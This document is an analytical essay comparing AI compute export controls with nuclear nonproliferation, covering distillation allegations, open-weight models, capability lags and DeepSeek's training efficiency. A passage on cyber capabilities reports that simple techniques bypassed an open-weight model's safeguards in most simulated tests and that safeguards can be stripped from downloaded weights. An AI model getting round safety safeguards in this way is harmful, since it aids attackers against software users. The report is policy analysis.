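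Having few suppliers makes it possible to refuse sales and keeps a refusal effective for longer, but the supplying government also has to keep refusing. Groves had no interest in selling uranium to Moscow. Nvidia, by contrast, loses revenue with every sale that BIS blocks, and it has lobbied against the controls. BIS loosened them in January 2026 and tightened them again in May and November.

### Whether denial buys time or speeds up substitutes

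Critics argue that the chip controls will help China in the long run. When Nvidia cannot sell its best chips in China, Huawei gains customers without having to compete against a better product, and their money pays for its next chips. Chinese officials also have more reason to subsidise the industry. Belfield accepts part of this argument, listing smuggling, methods that need less compute and domestic chips as responses that any such regime encourages. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, a newsletter post (Parekh, 2026), describes Huawei as increasingly central to Chinese AI now that Washington and the American developers are restricting smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation (training on another model's outputs) at the same time.

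The nuclear cases support the critics only in part. China worked harder for self-reliance after the Soviet letter of 1959, and it beat its eight-year plan by almost three years. But it had decided to build a bomb in 1955, when it was counting on Soviet help. Stalin ordered his crash programme because of Hiroshima, and would have done so even if the Trust had never existed. In each case, denial changed how the country pursued the bomb more than whether it pursued one. The same is true of Chinese chips, since China had made self-sufficiency in semiconductors a national goal by 2015, seven years before the first controls.

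Somala and Bye think Huawei will almost certainly not catch up with Nvidia by 2030, which weakens the critics' argument that export controls defeat their own purpose by speeding up the development of substitutes. Huawei plans a sevenfold improvement in performance over two generations of chips, but Nvidia is improving too, and Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind in both performance and total production. The main reason is the controls on chipmaking machines, which limit how many good chips Huawei can make to meet the demand created by the ban on chip sales. The critics would have a much stronger case if Washington had banned only the sale of chips.

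The time bought is harder to measure, but Moonshot has apparently made its own estimate. The *Business Times* reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the company expects the interval between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses its rented overseas chips entirely. Raschka put its newest model about three months behind the best closed ones. Suppose each release starts three months behind and the gap then grows by a month every month until the next one. With releases every six months, the company is on average

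3 + 6 ÷ 2 = 6 months

behind. With releases once a year the average is nine months, and just before each new model the gap reaches fifteen. This is optimistic, since a company with less compute may also start further behind. It also assumes that Moonshot finds no other chips, and it rests on anonymous sources at a company that has an interest in persuading governments that the rule is harmful, or investors that it is not.

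A delay of this size would matter more in AI than it did in the nuclear club, because a developer that is always nine months behind may never reach the frontier. To keep it behind, the United States would have to deny it each new generation of chips. Data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies when the November rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue doing so.

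## How know-how and finished models spread

Refusing to sell uranium or chips does not stop ideas from spreading. The fourth premise is that leaked knowledge is of little use to an outsider who lacks the scarce input. The Soviet case supports this, because Moscow had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb four years before it had enough plutonium to build one. In AI, the premise still largely holds for training new frontier models, but not for using a model once its developer has published the weights.

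### What the Soviet Union learned from a book and from spies

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released an official account of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report, as it became known, explained that reactors could make plutonium for bombs and described the enrichment methods that had worked, but left out almost everything about the design of the bomb. Groves approved its release partly so that the project's scientists would know what they could discuss and what they had to keep secret.

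A Russian edition of the Smyth Report, with a print run of about 30,000 copies, appeared early in 1946. Its readers learned mainly which methods worked. The United States had found this out by funding several at once. In the first American printing, Smyth also mentioned that some fission products had almost stopped the Hanford reactors, which was unexpected. The edition sold in American bookshops omitted that sentence, but the Russian translators compared the two versions and restored it.

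Spies supplied much of what the Smyth Report left out. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British bomb project, began passing secrets to Soviet intelligence in 1941. He worked on gaseous diffusion in New York from late 1943 and moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. In June 1945, weeks before the first test, he gave his courier a description of the plutonium bomb, including its main dimensions. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who also worked at Los Alamos, gave Moscow partial accounts that helped it check what Fuchs had sent.

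The device the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was a close copy of the American one. Soviet physicists had already worked out a lighter and more powerful design, which they tested in 1951, but Stalin's officials wanted the version they knew would work. Spying therefore helped more by reducing the risk of failure than by making up for any lack of ability.

Most estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet bomb project fall between one and two years. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress put it at 18 months or more. The historian David Holloway later judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one.

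Design was not the main obstacle to the Soviet bomb. The programme had a design by June 1945 but did not test a bomb until four years later, within months of producing enough plutonium. The first production reactor did not start until June 1948, and damaged fuel forced a long shutdown early the next year. When Stalin asked whether the plutonium could make two smaller bombs instead of one, Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, said it could not. Much of the value of the stolen and published information probably lay in showing which plants to build, though it did not reduce the size of the plants needed.

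### Designing a bomb from the library

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory began testing how hard it was to design a nuclear bomb without classified information. It called the study the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry about which country would get the bomb next. The laboratory hired two or three young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, and asked them to design a bomb of military value using only unclassified literature. When they wanted to know how an experiment would turn out, they described it in writing and experienced weapon designers gave them the result.

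The work ended in 1967, after about three person-years. The laboratory concluded that the design was credible and would probably have worked.

The Manhattan Project had needed a couple of thousand people at Los Alamos, but no one had built a bomb before. By 1964 any physicist knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published nuclear science. With that head start, the paper design took two people less than three years, while an enrichment plant or a set of production reactors still took thousands of workers and a large part of a national budget. The experiment left out manufacturing, and the weapon designers' answers spared the physicists some difficult laboratory work. It still shows that a state with a few good physicists was unlikely to fail for lack of a design.

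### Papers and people in AI

Published AI research spreads ideas much as the Smyth Report did for nuclear weapons, but it covers far more of the work. In 2017, Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Frontier developers have since become more secretive, but a new product still shows rivals what is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon achieved after the first had done it. When OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, it revealed little about how it had built the model. Several other developers released reasoning models within months, and some used several times less training compute.

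A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would use those months to move further ahead. Reading about a method does not replace experiments either. MiniMax and Zhipu (the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai) spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could copy everything that mattered.

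Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that papers leave out, including what failed. Fuchs committed a crime when he passed on what he had learned at Los Alamos. By contrast, an AI researcher is generally free to join a rival company, though not to bring the former employer's files, and California courts rarely enforce contracts that forbid such moves.

Hiring does not favour the developers with the least compute. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior research scientists at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Chinese researchers who go to American institutions also tend to stay. Hiring helped xAI catch up quickly, but xAI had plenty of money and chips, and hiring is less useful to a company that is short of both.

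### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation transfers part of what a model can do. The follower sends a stronger model a large number of questions and tasks, records the answers and trains its own model to produce them. A developer that distils its own model can use more than the answers. At each step it trains the smaller model to minimise

−Σ p(x) log q(x),

where p(x) is the larger model's probability for token x, q(x) is the smaller model's, and the sum runs over every possible next token. The smaller model thus learns which other tokens the larger one considered, and how likely it thought each of them was. A paying customer normally sees only the tokens that the model chose and can train only on those. This is ordinary training on another model's text, and Epoch AI considers the word "distillation" inaccurate for it, though nearly everyone uses it.

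Training on a stronger model's outputs saves compute because the stronger model has already found the solutions. In reinforcement learning, a model may fail at a hard task hundreds of times before it succeeds once. A follower can instead buy a correct solution for a few cents and train on it directly.

According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 into a smaller one. A distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 62 per cent on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 72 per cent for R1. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 34 per cent. The evidence on compute savings across many kinds of task is patchy, but Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs severalfold, though less than tenfold. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If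 distillation cut a follower's compute needs by two-thirds, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to a little over threefold.

Distillation also requires access to a better model than the follower's own. It helps a follower approach the leader but offers no obvious way to overtake it, and the leader can keep its strongest model private or sell it only to selected customers. The follower must also do much of its own reinforcement learning, because examples alone do not give a model reliable reasoning across many kinds of tasks.

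### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic made the first large accusation of the year on 23 February, alleging in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting about 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026).

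Anthropic later attributed a much larger total to Alibaba, over 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day. That is roughly one request per account every 100 seconds, day and night, which suggests automated use.

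In September, the US government also accused Chinese companies of distillation, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies alleged that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, often through resellers that hid the customer's identity. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

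China's Commerce Ministry rejected the agencies' claims as groundless. Its spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused the United States of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). After the June accusation, Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, described Anthropic's approach as kicking away the ladder. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

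Anthropic agrees with part of the ministry's reply, calling distillation a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models. But it accuses the Chinese companies of using false accounts and breaking its terms of service, which the ministry's point about common practice does not address. However, Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot check how they traced the accounts.

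The alleged volumes are large enough to matter. If the 151 million exchanges averaged 27 tokens each, they would contain the 4 billion tokens that were enough to distill R1. But the count isn't enough to determine how much of a finished Chinese model came from Claude. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy is harder to accept, because MiniMax and Zhipu, two of the six companies they named, spend most of their research compute on their own experiments.

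### A finished model that anyone can copy

Open weights transfer the whole model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. With four bits for each parameter, the file takes up

2.8 × 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes,

or 1.4 terabytes. It would fit on an ordinary hard drive, and a connection of one gigabit a second could download it in a little over three hours. The ten-thousandth copy costs as little as the first, and nobody has to give one up for someone else to get one. A state that somehow obtained a finished bomb in 1945 would have had one bomb, and each copy would have required more fissile material.

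A developer cannot take back a model once its weights are released. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that users can remove the safeguards from downloaded weights and run the model where nobody monitors it. AISI also lists benefits of open weights, such as keeping data private and having a model that no supplier can change or withdraw.

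The spread of hacking ability shows how briefly a developer can control access to a capability. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, because the model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of the paper's simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

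Chips still limit how much anyone can do with a downloaded model. One H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so Kimi K3's weights alone fill 18 of them, and the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends are enough for an office or a small agency. A company with millions of customers has to run many copies and needs thousands of chips. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. A country with the same weights but few chips could process only a small fraction of that for its citizens.

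Having the weights is also not enough to know how to train a better model. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. Nor can the owner tell from the weights which experiments failed. The weights do help with a successor in one way, because the owner can see the model's probabilities for every token and use them to distil it properly. With enough compute, a newcomer could use Kimi K3 as a teacher and reach roughly the same level more cheaply. Going further would take the experiments and reinforcement learning for which the leaders use most of their research compute.

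### How many months behind

The capability lag is the time a follower takes to reach a level of capability after the leader does. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May. For each day in that period, it took the open model with the highest score on its capabilities index and counted back to the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better.

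Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated it many times from random samples of the test results. It counted a closed model as "clearly better" if the open model beat it in fewer than 5 per cent of the recalculations, which gives the open model the benefit of the doubt. If an open model counts as having caught up only when its best estimate is higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to six months.

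*How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and about 110 data points. For most of the benchmarks, it measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score, such as 30 or 35 per cent, and an open model passing the same score. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. The recent lag is four to six months on the nine benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on the eight with private questions.

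The clock method tends to produce longer lags than Epoch AI's method. Suppose closed models pass 30 per cent in January and 40 per cent in June, and an open model passes both marks in November. The clock method gives lags of ten months and five months, while Epoch AI's method would give only the five-month lag, counted from June.

That cannot explain the difference between private and public tests, because the study applies the same method to both. The most likely cause is that developers of open models train on public questions, or very similar ones, which raises their scores more than it improves their models. Flaws in the data may also exaggerate the gap on private tests. Private testers often use outside companies to host open models, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test that supplies two of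 the eight private benchmarks. For unfamiliar work, six months or more is a safer estimate of the gap than four.

Researchers have measured cyber capabilities separately. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and placed GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, level with the best closed models of four months earlier. In simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack step by step, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that lag for GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index.

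Mozilla worked from METR's data on the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could. If the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, the lag is

5.5 × log₂ 1.74 ≈ 4.4 months.

| Source | Basis of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Capabilities index | 4 months; 6 by the stricter criterion |
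| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |

Most of these figures probably underestimate how far the open developers are behind because, as Epoch AI points out, leading companies do not always release their best models.

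The size of open models' lag is clearer than its trend since January 2025. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag was shortest that month, when DeepSeek released R1, and has since grown on both private and public tests. Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, a month less than in early 2026.

Later evidence suggests instead that the gap between open and closed models is narrowing. AISI found that open models released between January and September 2025 lagged by six to ten months in cyber capabilities, and measured a lag of four to seven months in the summer of 2026. In Mozilla's data, the length of tasks that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. Raschka calculates each lag using the weights' release date, and finds 130 days for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

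Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap moves in cycles. A leading company opens a new era, such as reasoning models or models that carry out long tasks on a computer, and the others then work out how it was done. By their count, open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the next era. They conclude that the catching-up time halves with each era. Three eras are little evidence for such a rule, and the result depends on which model is chosen to start each one. If the latest era starts with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the figure is six months. They also admit that they prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests.

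The lag therefore probably widened during 2025 and narrowed in the second half of 2026. Some of the evidence for the narrowing comes from public tests, on which open models look better than they are, but AISI also found a narrowing in its own hacking tests.

### Whether followers will go on releasing

All these lags measure what outsiders can download, so they depend on developers continuing to publish weights. The main source of the best open models has already changed once. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) wrote in February that the leading open models of the previous year had all come from China, whereas earlier they had almost always been Meta's Llama models. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 the company was moving towards closed models and planned to offer open versions eventually. Baidu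 switched from closed to open models after DeepSeek released R1.

Moonshot has so far kept publishing its models' weights. It announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and released the weights later. Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale on 23 October, and its weights followed on 4 November. That delay accounts for 12 of the 64 days in Raschka's figure.

Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November as a rival to the best American models. Alibaba did not release the weights. This was not a big change for the company. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through paid access, while Alibaba published the weights of smaller Qwen models.

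The companies' positions may explain the difference. A developer well behind the leaders gains users and attention by giving its model away, and it loses little revenue because few customers would pay much for the model. It gives up more revenue as its model approaches the best. Alibaba also owns a large cloud business and can sell access to Qwen itself, whereas Moonshot is short of chips and reaches more users if other companies run its model. If this explanation is right, catching up with the leaders or getting more chips will weaken Moonshot's incentive to publish.

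Governments could also end the release of open weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would not remove existing copies, but they would fall further behind with every new closed model. Users also have some protection because more than one developer publishes weights. If Moonshot had not released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon's Ergo would still have been available, and the lag on 3 December would have been at most 177 days instead of 93.

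## DeepSeek and the effect of cheaper training

The fourth premise rules out leaked knowledge and also cheaper methods that would let an outsider manage with far less of the scarce input. DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded in Hangzhou in 2023 and financed through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, seemed to have found such methods in December 2024. It released a model called V3 that was about as good as the leading American chatbots of the previous summer, and it put the cost of the training run at less than $6 million.

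More efficient training methods let newcomers reach a given level of capability with fewer chips. But the leaders can use similar methods on many more chips, so newcomers reach the leaders' earlier level while the leaders move further ahead. Enriching uranium also became much cheaper from the 1960s on, but the result was different because the amount of material a bomb needs did not rise.

### What the training run cost

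The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the number of chip-hours used for training. The chip was the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
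| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek had 2,048 of these chips in the cluster, so pretraining took about 54 days. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. With 14.8 trillion tokens of training text, the usual formula gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before DeepSeek's V3, uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token. Training it on 15.6 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than eleven times as much as V3. Yet V3 scored 75.9 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, against 73.3 per cent for Llama. Some of the difference in compute came from Meta's choice of a simple, stable design over an efficient one.

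DeepSeek saved money because training V3 took few operations. Its chip time was not unusually cheap. At DeepSeek's price per operation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $170 million, slightly more than the $140 million it would cost on rented H100s.

### What the price left out

The $5.576 million in DeepSeek's report covers only the final run. It excludes salaries, earlier research, and the trial runs in which DeepSeek's researchers compared designs and data. It also prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them for only two months. The $10,000 for post-training is incomplete too, because V3 learned some of its reasoning from an internal model of DeepSeek's R1 series, and the figure doesn't include that model's training.

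SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. It put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of running them at another $944 million. DeepSeek has not confirmed these figures. If they are roughly right, the servers cost almost 300 times as much as the V3 training run, although they were also used to train other models and serve customers. The cluster that trained V3 had about 4 per cent of the estimated 50,000 chips.

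On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value as investors worried that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought. OpenAI had about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the time, and the estimate of DeepSeek's hardware implies that DeepSeek had at most an eighth as much compute. DeepSeek was also several months behind. Its achievement was impressive, but it was far from developing a frontier model for $6 million.

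### How DeepSeek saved compute

The largest saving came from a design called a mixture of experts. Each layer of an ordinary language model has an attention step, which relates a token to earlier ones, and a large network that then processes each token separately. In most of its layers, V3 replaces the large network with 257 small ones, called experts. One expert processes every token. The model calculates how well each of the other 256 matches the token and sends the token to the best eight.

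Without any correction, a few experts would receive most of the tokens while the chips that hold the others sat idle. DeepSeek's training program therefore adds a small bonus to each expert's matching score. The program lowers the bonus for experts that have received too many tokens and raises it for those that have received too few. The bonus affects which experts the model picks, but not how much weight it gives their results.

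If V3 had used all 671 billion of its parameters on every token, pretraining would have taken 18 times as many operations. That comparison overstates the saving in computation, because such a model would also have been better. Running V3 still requires keeping every parameter in memory.

DeepSeek also compressed the attention memory. To produce each new token, a model uses stored vectors (lists of numbers) for every earlier token. With V3's dimensions, the standard method would store 32,768 numbers per token in each of 61 layers. V3 stores a compressed list of 576 and reconstructs the rest as needed. At two bytes per number, a text of 100,000 tokens takes up about 7 gigabytes instead of 400. DeepSeek's lead over rivals was smaller because they compress this memory in other ways, though Llama 3.1 405B still needs about seven times as much per token as V3. The saving is greatest when the model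 writes long answers, both for customers and during reinforcement learning.

The third technique was 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles a chip's speed and halves the memory for each number. But eight bits can represent only 256 values. If one number in a large group is much bigger than the rest, a scale that fits it rounds many of the others to zero. DeepSeek divided the numbers into small blocks, gave each block its own scale and kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. In its report, DeepSeek describes V3 as the first demonstration that 8-bit training works at such a large scale.

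The H800's slow connections between chips were a particular problem for a mixture-of-experts model, because tokens often have to move to other chips to reach their experts. DeepSeek had chips send data for one part of a batch while calculating another, which avoided most of the waiting. It published all of these methods, so companies with far more chips could use them too.

### From R1 to V4.1

DeepSeek made R1, its reasoning model, by applying reinforcement learning to the pretrained V3. The company reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that this took 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. Training both models therefore cost about $5.9 million, again excluding research, failed attempts and staff.

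V4 followed in the first half of 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it kept V3's mixture-of-experts design, with changes to how experts are selected, and was still trained to predict several tokens ahead. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters.

V4.1-Flash replaced it in September. DeepSeek (2026) announced that the model has 552 billion parameters and uses 8 billion of them on each token it reads and 16 billion on each token it writes. 量子位's *DeepSeek V4.1重回国产一哥！全新架构非对称Transformer，Engram用上了* explains that reading uses fewer parameters because most of a prompt goes through only the first 20 of the model's 40 layers. The later layers draw their memory of the prompt from the twentieth. This almost halves the computation needed to read a long prompt, which helps agents that reread the same material during long tasks. The model's attention memory is 1/437 the size of that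 in DeepSeek's first model.

量子位 gives the pretraining text as 45 trillion tokens. In pretraining the model has to predict every token, so the larger figure of 16 billion parameters applies:

6 × 16 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is only about 30 per cent more than V3 needed, though the new model is much better. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek says it used on a larger scale than before. Better methods, better data and the extra reinforcement learning must account for nearly all of the improvement.

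| Model | Release | Distance from the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | Comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were six to seven months old |
| R1 | January 2025 | About four months behind OpenAI's first reasoning model |
| V4-Pro | First half of 2026 | Three to six months, by DeepSeek's own estimate |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | Ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on some published tests |

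The last row is probably too favourable. Franzen (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that early outside tests pointed to a lower price for a given performance rather than a clear lead in capability. The price advantage is large, with DeepSeek charging $0.60 per million output tokens off-peak.

After almost two years of such savings, DeepSeek is still behind the leaders and still wants more compute, which suggests that efficient methods have not made compute unimportant. 快科技's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the company is training a model with 2 trillion parameters and plans one with 8 trillion. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek has helped adapt software for Huawei's chips partly because it cannot buy the compute it needs.

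### Why followers get closer without catching up

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains this pattern with two effects. Under the access effect, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. For example, training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Under the performance effect, a given budget pays for a better model, so the developers with the most compute can also train better models.

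Suppose that a model's score depends on compute and on the efficiency of the training methods as follows:

score = 10 × log₁₀(efficiency × compute).

The leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 10.

| Efficiency | Follower's score | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 24.8 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 100 | 30 | 40 |

Once methods are ten times as efficient, the follower reaches 20, where the leader began, and the leader reaches 30. The follower can reach every level the leader has reached, but remains 10 points behind.

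The speed of progress determines how long the follower has to wait. If efficiency improves g-fold a year, making up for a tenfold shortage of compute takes

log 10 ÷ log g years.

That is 25 months with g = 3 and 15 months with g = 6. Faster progress therefore shortens the lag in months even if the follower remains as far behind in points, so a lag of a few months is weak evidence that compute no longer matters.

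The example assumes that scores can rise without limit, but Pilz and colleagues point out that some tasks have a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so better methods gain a leader almost nothing on that task and followers catch up. Models may already be near such a ceiling at sorting a business's mail, but as far as anyone can tell, they are not near one in mathematical research or finding software flaws.

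It also assumes that everyone has the same methods. In practice the leaders keep theirs secret while DeepSeek publishes, so the leaders can adopt DeepSeek's savings more easily than DeepSeek can adopt theirs. Some methods also work better at larger scale, so a developer with more compute gains more from the same idea. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a mixture of experts improves efficiency by 10 per cent in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold in one of 10²⁵. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a real case, the Transformer, whose advantage over the older designs it replaced grew with model size.

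### Whether compute or methods moved the frontier

How much each effect matters depends on what has driven progress at the frontier, and two recent accounts seem to conflict. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences at the frontier to training compute. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that better algorithms had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years.

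Mertens and colleagues collected data on 809 models from between October 2022 and March 2025, including their MMLU-Pro scores. For a model with score s, adjusted for lucky guesses, they estimated

ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder.

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Ten times more compute adds 0.79 to it, which would raise a score of 50 per cent to 69. The period term measures methods that all developers share. By the last period it had risen by 0.69, as much as a

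10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79) ≈ 7.5-fold

increase in compute would have added. The developer term measures what one company does better than others, the "secret sauce" of the title.

They then compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30 to 85 per cent, or about 2.5 in log-odds. GPT-4.5 had about 5,000 times as much compute, which by itself would have added 2.9. Shared methods added 0.7 and OpenAI's own advantage added 0.3, but GPT-4.5 turned compute into performance less efficiently than OpenAI's other models, which subtracted 1.3.

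Methods mattered much more below the frontier. Among the main developers, the compute needed for a score of about 15 per cent fell 50-fold. Surprisingly, DeepSeek does not stand out in this data. By the study's estimate, it used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, while Microsoft used it 60 times as efficiently. The estimate for DeepSeek is too imprecise to distinguish it from the small developers.

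Kaplan's evidence comes mainly from the 2026 Claude models that needed less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. 凤凰网 reports that he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single run. IT之家 reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs barely grow.

Much of the disagreement comes from reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of them, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while reasoning. Kaplan's figures, which use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, show how much the results depend on whether reasoning models are included.

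| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four, but o1 beat it with pretraining no better than GPT-4o's because OpenAI had added a great deal of reinforcement learning. The effect was smaller for Claude. Three successive Sonnet models had almost identical pretraining losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Mertens and colleagues found that frontier progress depended less on scale when they included the ten reasoning models, although compute remained the largest factor.

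The study's figure for GPT-4.5's training run, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is also doubtful. For closed models like this one, the study relied on a website's estimates. Outsiders have often overestimated Anthropic's training compute, so they may have done the same for OpenAI. If the GPT-4.5 figure is ten times too high, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.1, which is still three times that of shared methods. The study's results were similar without the website's estimates.

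The two sides also measure different things. The study counts the compute in a model's training run, and Kaplan's comparison is with the same quantity. But better algorithms come out of experiments, which use compute of their own. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in methods is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

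With the same researchers, ten times more research compute would then make methods improve 2.8 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, but some of the progress that Kaplan credits to algorithms came from the compute Anthropic used for research. Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

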